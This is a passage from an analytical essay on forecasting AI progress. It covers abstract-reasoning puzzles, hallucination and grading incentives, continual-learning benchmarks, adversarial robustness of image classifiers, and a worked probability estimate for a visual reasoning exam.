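| 1. Steady gains at a payable cost? | No. A huge increase in pretraining had added about five points |
| 2. Do they survive new variants and repeated tries? | No. Every puzzle is a new variant, and models failed nearly all of them |
| 3. A limit at any size? | Yes, for a model that answers in one pass. Written steps lift it |
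| 4. A missing part that works in a small system? | Yes. Written steps and automatic checking of answers already helped on school mathematics |
| 5. Does spending compute differently help? | Yes, dramatically |

The fifth answer comes from an experiment in June 2024, when the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example grids. This method solved about half of a public set. The public puzzles are somewhat easier than the private ones used for the 5% score, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference between the two results. GPT-4o could already find many of the rules, but not reliably in a single attempt.

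Chollet and other critics were right that more pretraining alone would not have solved these puzzles at any scale a developer could afford, and by 2024 it did little to help. Supporters of scale were right about most of what happened next, because reasoning training was general and kept improving as developers put more compute into it. Reasoning training also depended on earlier growth in pretraining, because a checker can reward right answers only if the model sometimes produces them, and a model as small as GPT-2 almost never would have.

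The missing idea was a method that developers found about five years after Chollet published the puzzles. The critics therefore had a better case that a gap existed than anyone had for predicting that it would last for decades.

### Confident false statements

Language models have become more knowledgeable with scale, but they still make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that pretraining produces such errors and that they persist because of how developers grade models.

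Their argument about pretraining compares writing with judging. Take a list of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors, and use the model to sort them by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in sorting − small corrections

One correction depends on the number of wrong answers for each right one, and the other on how badly calibrated the model is. So a well-calibrated model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will also generate false ones.

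Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. The share of training examples about people mentioned only once is a good estimate of how often the next birthday will belong to someone not mentioned at all. If that share is 20%, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, the exact formula gives an error rate of at least 18%, with 99% probability. Adding more text doesn't remove the problem, because it brings in more people who appear only once.

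The theorem applies only to pretrained models that are calibrated and try to answer. A program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make anything up. Developers could train models to do something similar, but most tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for saying "I don't know."

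Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others.

| Grading | Score if it guesses | Score if it admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer, 0 for anything else | 70 | 60 |
| The same, but minus 3 points for a wrong answer | −20 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues propose adding such a penalty to existing benchmarks and stating it in the instructions. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 at 50%, 3 at 75% (their paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at 90%.

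OpenAI's 2025 results show how much a model can reduce its errors by declining to answer. On a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy alone would still put o4-mini first. High accuracy also did not prevent frequent wrong answers in a test of factual knowledge that the company Artificial Analysis reported in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 53%, but when it failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time.

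*Innovation* (2026) points out a weakness in the earlier theory on which this one builds. The earlier theory counts anything in the distribution of training documents as a "fact", whether or not it is true, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something true that Wikipedia lacked. The 2025 version defines errors as plausible falsehoods, but it has to assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real text contains some, so the true error rate should be higher, and the objection doesn't show that scale would solve the problem. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made a more practical objection, that users might abandon a chatbot that often admitted it didn't know. If so, companies have a reason not to make full use of a fix that already exists.

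Some false statements have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the company's reasoning model counted letters reliably by spelling the word out. Reasoning training can fix errors like this, but it can't supply the birthday of someone who appears in none of the model's training text, though a search engine might.

The third question matters most for this gap. The answer is yes for pretraining at any size, but the theory and a basic method for getting around the limit already exist. The prediction that larger models will stop making things up has weak support. A prediction that their error rate will fall depends on whether developers and customers start rewarding "I don't know" as an answer.

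### Learning on the job

A released model's parameters normally stay fixed, so it can carry lessons from one job to the next only as saved text. Retraining the model on each day's work tends to damage what it already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

The same article includes some confident forecasts. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, went further and predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

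Nobody can score "satisfying", but two benchmarks measure something close. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems long series of related tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and it should need fewer queries as it learns what the labels mean. Halfway through, the researchers change the database so that some of this knowledge goes out of date. They run each system with and without memory of the earlier tasks, and calculate:

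gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it would have a gain of 25%. The best system in the study had a gain of 25.4%, and it simply kept the whole history in its input. Systems designed to manage memory did worse, including the most expensive system in the study, which had a gain of 8.6%. Agents often kept early mistaken conclusions even when the feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

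Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests models on an obscure board game with 21 objectives. Models play it ten times, taking notes, and only the last two games are scored. In July 2026, the eight practice games either didn't help the models or made them worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the test, and other leading models were completing two or three more. That is fast progress, but Epoch AI also found that playing 18 games helped little more than playing ten, while people may need dozens of games to master this one.

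All of this learning is in notes and saved text, and the main question is whether that will be enough. Patel set out the case that it will in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). New employees often take six months to become useful, and developers might eventually fit six months of experience into a model's input. During training, models learn far less from each example than people do, but developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

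Patel himself doubts it. Reinforcement learning works best when thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Programming allows that, but nobody can replay an election or the founding of a company a thousand times, so a model has to learn such tasks from very few examples. An input also becomes unmanageable if it keeps growing with every customer's history, and Patel thinks people learn general lessons partly because they compress their experience instead of storing it all.

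Researchers have candidates for the missing part. Late in 2025 Google described a design called Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. A small prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results did not solve forgetting. He added that companies have a reason to keep parameters fixed, because a model that changes with every user is harder to test and trust.

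### Images with tiny changes

Researchers have known since 2013 that an attacker can make an image classifier mislabel an image, such as calling a horse a frog, by changing it so slightly that people hardly notice. The attacker calculates which small changes to the pixels will most increase the classifier's error. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as ships and cats, and lets the attacker change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 steps out of 255.

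Classifiers get nearly 100% of the unaltered pictures right. The main defence is to attack the pictures during training too, which takes about nine times as much compute per training step. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), this defence and later improvements to it raised accuracy under attack from 44% to 71% in six years, but extra compute helped less than it does in ordinary training.

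Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws for adversarial robustness and used them to train a better model. The model reached 74% after training on 300 million artificial images, using more than 10²¹ calculations. They estimated that matching people by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly a billion times as many. That would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 3,000 years.

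A billionfold increase may be feasible, because the largest AI training runs are already much bigger than this one. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, as outsiders estimate, and the largest runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year, one of them will reach 10³⁰ in about 2031. The obstacle is that nobody would pay for the world's largest training run just to sort thumbnails into ten categories.

The estimate also revealed a fault in the test. The fitted curve levels off near 90%. People also scored about 90% in a small experiment, because roughly one in ten attacked pictures no longer matched its label. A forecast that classifiers will reach 100% on this benchmark should therefore fail even if they come to match human vision. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only valid pictures, along with more efficient training and better network designs.

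Scale also helps little with larger changes to images, which are a separate problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 models on random noise, masked areas and changes of style. Ten times the data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. If those are proportional cuts, halving the success rate would take nearly five tenfold increases in model size, or about 21 tenfold increases in data.

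Progress on the original test has stopped, at least in public. In April 2026, Bartoldson's 2024 model still led the RobustBench leaderboard at 73.71%. Another model initially scored 75.28%, but a stronger attack cut its score to 73.10%. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 models listed for this test all date from 2018 to 2024. Researchers may have run out of ideas, or they may have moved on to attacks on language models.

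| Question | Learning on the job, late 2026 | Resisting tiny image changes, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Steady gains at a payable cost? | Too early to say. Gains from practice appeared only between July and October | No. Gains are steady but cost far too much |
| 2. Do they survive new variants and repeated tries? | Partly. Agents struggle when old knowledge goes out of date | Often not. New attacks lower published scores |
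| 3. A limit at any size? | Yes, if parameters stay fixed. Notes get round it to an unknown extent | A fitted curve, not a proof, levels off near 90% |
| 4. A missing part that works in a small system? | Perhaps. Hope updates itself at several speeds but still forgets | No. Training on attacked images helps, but nothing known comes near human performance cheaply |
| 5. Does spending compute differently help? | Yes. Keeping the full history beat most special memory systems | A little. Better settings gave the same result with 20% less training compute |

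AI systems seem to lack a method for learning on the job. Researchers can measure this ability, they have several designs to try, and notes alone have recently begun to work. Longer inputs and better note-taking could also be enough without a new method. Douglas's forecast for 2026 looks too early on this evidence, though probably not by decades.

Image classifiers may be missing a theory of why small changes to a picture fool them. One explanation is that networks respond too simply to many small changes that all push in the same direction. Another is that they rely on real patterns in the pictures that people can't see. Researchers have not settled on either, so they design defences largely by trial and error, and new attacks then break them. People show that much better performance is possible, and a reliable test of any new defence already exists, so someone could still find a method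 before the theory, as the Wrights did. But until someone shows even a small system that resists these attacks well enough, more computing power is a poor reason to expect a solution by any particular date.

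## Turning the evidence into a probability

Leading AI models also misread ordinary, unaltered pictures that most people find easy. Google published a test of such mistakes in November 2026. The test suits a worked forecast because the best models already score close to perfect, and observers disagree about what causes the remaining errors.

### The exam and the claim

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that follow the same logic. On the strict measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure.

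A forecast about the best model should start from that model's own score rather than that average. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives individual scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the strict measure and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, so people also get some of the "easy for people" questions wrong.

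A claim that someone could score might read:

> By 31 December 2027, Google's public leaderboard will show at least one model scoring 95% or more on the strict measure of Humanity's First Exam, using the 544 questions of 24 November 2026 and the launch rules, which allow no web search or code.

The claim has to name the version of the exam because the questions may change. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, invites the public to submit new questions that current models fail. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers of that much harder test replaced some easy questions with harder ones in September 2026, in a version that they keep updating. If Google stops running the original 544 questions, the forecast should be void.

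To reach 95%, Astra needs to pass three or four more families, which means cutting its failure rate by about a third, from 7.6% to 5%. If its errors were random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Astra managed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. Fixing one or two weak spots could therefore raise the score quickly.

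### How similar forecasts turned out

Forecasts about benchmarks have mostly been too low since 2022, which is a reason to start with a fairly high probability. But scores on SWE-bench and on Humanity's Last Exam, the harder test, stalled below the forecasts. The exam's creators thought a score above 50% by the end of 2025 was plausible. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the best score in February 2026 was 48.4%.

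A high score can also stall because the test contains mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with wrong or physically impossible reference answers. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. Google's exam seems less likely to have this problem. For every original question, at least three of four human raters agreed with the answer, and each of the five best models solved every family at least once when it could retry.

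### The waiting rule with two clocks

In September 2023, about 3.2 years before this forecast, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a model that could read pictures. The deadline is 1.07 years away. If the wait is counted from that release, the waiting rule, t/(T + t), gives a probability of 1.07/4.27, or 25%.

The other estimate is based on cumulative computing power. If that total grows 3.6-fold a year, it will be 3.9 times as large by the deadline, which puts the chance that the capability arrives by then at about 75%, provided that computing power is what models lack.

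Counting years from 1966, when an MIT lab made computer vision a summer project, gives a probability of less than 2%. None of these figures reflects how close the best model already is, so the trend deserves more weight.

### The trend on the log-odds scale

On the log-odds scale, 92.4% is 2.50 and 95% is 2.94. Reaching 95% by the deadline requires a gain of about 0.42 a year on that scale. The exam is less than two weeks old, so nobody has a series of scores on it to measure a trend from.

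Kelly reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, but the way Google chose the questions exaggerates it. In May and June 2026, Kelly's team tried each original question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one model failed at least once. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the same models would probably do better on a second attempt without any improvement.

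A forecaster therefore has to use a rate from other visual tests. The best-known is ImageNet, where programs name the main object in a photograph. The table shows the winning entries when programs had five guesses, and roughly the best published results when they had one.

| Test and period | Change in accuracy | Log-odds gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses, 2014–2015 | 93.3% to 96.4% | 0.65 |
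| ImageNet, five guesses, 2015–2016 | 96.4% to 97.0% | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, five guesses, 2016–2017 | 97.0% to 97.7% | 0.27 |
| ImageNet, one guess, 2021–2023 | About 90% to 91% | About 0.06 |
| Needed on Google's exam by the end of 2027 | 92.4% to 95% | 0.42 |

When allowed five guesses per photograph, programs went from 93.3% to well past 95% in one year, and then progress slowed. With one guess, they stalled near 91%, partly because some photographs have wrong labels or show several objects. At that rate, scores on Google's exam would take more than seven years to reach 95%.

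Recent models have improved faster on another visual test, though from much lower scores. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car could fit between two parked ones. People scored 93.1% and the best model 53.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, a log-odds gain of 0.61 between releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.0%, 31.2% and 46.6%, so the log-odds gain was 0.06 for the first new release and 0.65 for the second.

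There is also some evidence that strict scores catch up with lenient ones as models get stronger. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reworded text questions and compared how often models were right on at least one wording with how often they were right on every wording. The gap tended to be widest for middling models and narrower for the strongest.

### The five questions

| Question | Answer for easy visual questions in late 2026 |
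|---|---|
| 1. Steady gains at a payable cost? | Probably. Newer models do better on visual tests and companies are already paying for them, but this exam has only one round of scores |
| 2. Do they survive new variants and repeated tries? | Mostly for Astra, much less for Fable 5.2 |
| 3. A limit at any size? | None known, provided the picture contains the answer |
| 4. A missing part that works in a small system? | Partly. Researchers can locate some errors but have no general cure |
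| 5. Does spending compute differently help? | A little. Longer reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text |

Failures on variants are often more than bad luck. *Chartographer* (2026) tested an older GPT model on charts and altered versions of them, and found 321 cases in which the model read the original correctly but at least one altered version incorrectly. When the full test was repeated twice, the model again got the original right and at least one altered version wrong both times in 67.3% of those cases.

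The third answer depends on what information reaches the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no model of any size can exceed the ceiling

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of it the input removes. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, which is two bits of uncertainty, and a blurred photograph rules out two of them. The photograph supplies one bit, so the ceiling is 0.5. If a sharp photograph settles the question, the ceiling is 1, and the theorem sets no limit. But if a model shrinks the sharp photograph before processing it and loses the detail, the ceiling for that model is again below 1, and adding parameters to its later layers would not recover the detail.

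One experiment suggests that the exam's remaining errors may come from misreading visual detail. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) asked a model to name letters in pictures and tracked which part of the picture it was using. Most of its errors were letters that appeared nowhere in the picture, such as O for Q. In 97.6% of those errors, the model was using the right part of the picture, so it had found the letter but misread it. In their own test, Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of failures to perception and only 5% to faulty logic. If the exam's remaining errors are similar, developers need models that read detail better, which seems more like a missing method than a missing theory.

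That would also explain the fifth answer. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games at maximum reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort. Thinking longer can't help as much when the model has misread the picture. A different procedure may help more. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) split the labelling of 43 video clips into stages and added further checks. The system then labelled 32 clips correctly in all three runs, up from 26. That is a small sample, and Google's exam doesn't allow outside tools, so a similar gain would count only if developers built the procedure into the model.

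### Combining the estimates

The forecast depends on whether scale is enough, so it helps to estimate each case separately and then combine them:

P = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the chance that scale is enough, a is the chance of reaching 95% by the deadline if scale is enough, and b is the chance of reaching it by then if a new idea is also needed. "Scale" includes larger models, more pictures and more of the training methods that companies already use. The three inputs below are illustrative judgments, and another careful forecaster could choose different ones.

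- **s = 0.6.** Newer models keep improving on visual tests and no known limit applies, but extra reasoning helps little, and the errors in perception have no general cure.
- **a = 0.85.** The required gain is smaller than recent models have made in a single release on another visual test, but ImageNet shows that progress can slow near the top.
- **b = 0.25.** Someone would have to find the missing method and put it into a leading model within 13 months. The calendar clock gives 25% for a wait of that length.

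The result is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.51 + 0.10, or 61%. The next table changes only s.

| Chance that scale is enough | Calculation | Probability of 95% by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.25 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.25 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.25 | 79% |

A sceptic and an enthusiast who disagree strongly about scale therefore end up 36 percentage points apart, and neither is close to certain. The input most open to dispute is b, because Astra needs only three or four more families, and a developer might gain those through small fixes without finding the missing method. Raising b to 0.5 increases the estimate from 61% to 71%. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate benchmark scores since 2022, which suggests that 61% is more likely to be too low than too high.

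A forecast of 95% requires changing more than s, because even if scale is certain to be enough, the formula gives only 85%, the value of a. With s = 0.95, a = 0.98 and b = 0.4, the result is 95%. To justify those inputs, a forecaster would need something like several months of strict scores rising quickly at more than one company, along with evidence that the remaining errors shrink as models grow. A credible report that an unreleased model had already passed 95% on the same questions would also justify them. Astra's 97.8% is not enough because it was scored on a single try, which is a different measure.

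### Adjusting for the speaker

A confident prediction is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. The adjustment uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the prediction is true / chance of the statement if it is false)

A 61% forecast has odds of 0.61/0.39, or 1.56. Suppose the head of an AI company says that models will pass 95% by the deadline. If they would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the statement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the forecast rises only to 64%. If a forecaster with a good record would say it 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, their statement multiplies the odds by 4, and the forecast rises to 86%.

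A speaker's past forecasts are the best guide to these chances, if someone has graded all of them. When the record is short, it helps to consider the speaker's interests. In February 2025, Fortune quoted a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest as saying that Humanity's Last Exam "could be saturated within the next 12 months" (Fortune, 2025). A year later the best score was 48.4%. Technology investors have a reason to expect fast progress, and "could" leaves room for failure, so the statement should not have moved a forecast much even at the time. Critics who have built a reputation on the limits of AI have an interest in the opposite answer, so their predictions need the same adjustment.

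A forecaster's access to information can matter more than their vested interest. Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions private, so its staff could test an unreleased model on them before outsiders knew the result. A specific forecast from those staff would deserve more attention than a general one from a rival company.

### Updating after new results

The same formula can update the forecast when new scores come out. Suppose nobody has beaten 92.4% by the end of June 2027. A forecaster might give such a stall a 30% chance if some model is going to reach 95% by December, and a 70% chance if none is. The odds then fall from 1.56 to 0.67, and the forecast falls to 40%. If the best score has instead reached 94%, and the forecaster gives that a 50% chance in the first case and a 20% chance in the second, the forecast rises to 80%. Setting these chances before the results come out makes it harder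 to explain away a disappointing result.

Small changes in score may be noise. *CrossProjection* (2026) reports that a model given the same 96 questions about building plans twice got 46 right each time, but ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. On Google's exam, a model can lose a whole family because of one changed answer. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, also warns that scores shift with how much computing a model uses for each answer. A rise of one point, which is one or two families, should therefore hardly change the forecast. But chance variation makes the claim slightly easier to satisfy, because only one model needs to reach 95% once.

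A forecaster should also update the inputs. If a much larger model made just as many mistakes on pictures, that would lower both *s* and the final probability. If months pass with no new scores, *a* should fall, because less time remains.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

A forecaster can easily count the same result more than once. Rojas and Faisal both report Astra's 92.4%, but they describe the same run by Google, so the two reports count as one result.

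Results from several models are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, two leading models from different companies tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. Guo and colleagues found that when five or more models failed a question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Five companies working on the exam therefore don't have five independent chances of reaching 95%, because the same obstacle may stop all of them.

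One remedy is to write each piece of evidence next to the one input it changes. In the worked forecast, the rates from ImageNet and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* mainly support *a*, the evidence about causes supports *s*, and the calendar clock supports *b*. The 75% from the computing clock is only a check on *a*, because that clock already assumes scale is enough. None of the three inputs uses the general record of benchmark forecasts, so it can serve as a check on the final figure.

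### Checking a claim that it will never come

Adding the same exam and deadline to "AI will never read pictures reliably" turns it into a forecast that no model will reach 95% on the exam by the end of 2027. The worked inputs give that forecast a 39% chance of being right. To be 95% sure of it, a sceptic would have to get P down to 5%. Certainty that an idea is missing (s = 0) only lowers P to 25%, so the sceptic also needs a reason to think that nobody will find the idea, or a way round it, within 13 months.

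A good reason would be a limit that applies to every design, or faults in the test. If more than 5% of the families had wrong reference answers, a model that read every picture correctly would score below 95%. The forecast about the score would then be right even though the claim about reading pictures was wrong.

The sceptic's position is much harder to defend without a deadline. Someone who gives the capability a 10% chance of arriving each year should give it a 65% chance of arriving within ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To say "never" with confidence, they need a reason to think the yearly chance is close to zero and will stay there.

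### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using an easier measure | The speaker cites 98% on a single try as proof of reliability |
| Leaving the target open | The prediction has no date, or the test can change without anyone noticing |
| Counting points instead of errors | "Only 2.6 points to go" hides the need to remove a third of the failures |
| Choosing the clock that suits the conclusion | The speaker gives one starting date or one measure of effort and does not try another |
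| Borrowing a trend from a different skill | Progress in mathematics supports a date for reading pictures |
| Treating one failed method as a limit on all methods | The evidence concerns today's models, but the conclusion says "AI" or "never" |
| Ignoring faults in the test | The forecast assumes that a perfect system would score 100% |
| Claiming more certainty than the inputs allow | The speaker says 95% but also admits that a new idea may be necessary |
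| Counting one result several times | The sources all lead back to the same experiment |
| Never updating | The forecast stays the same after a good result and after a bad one |
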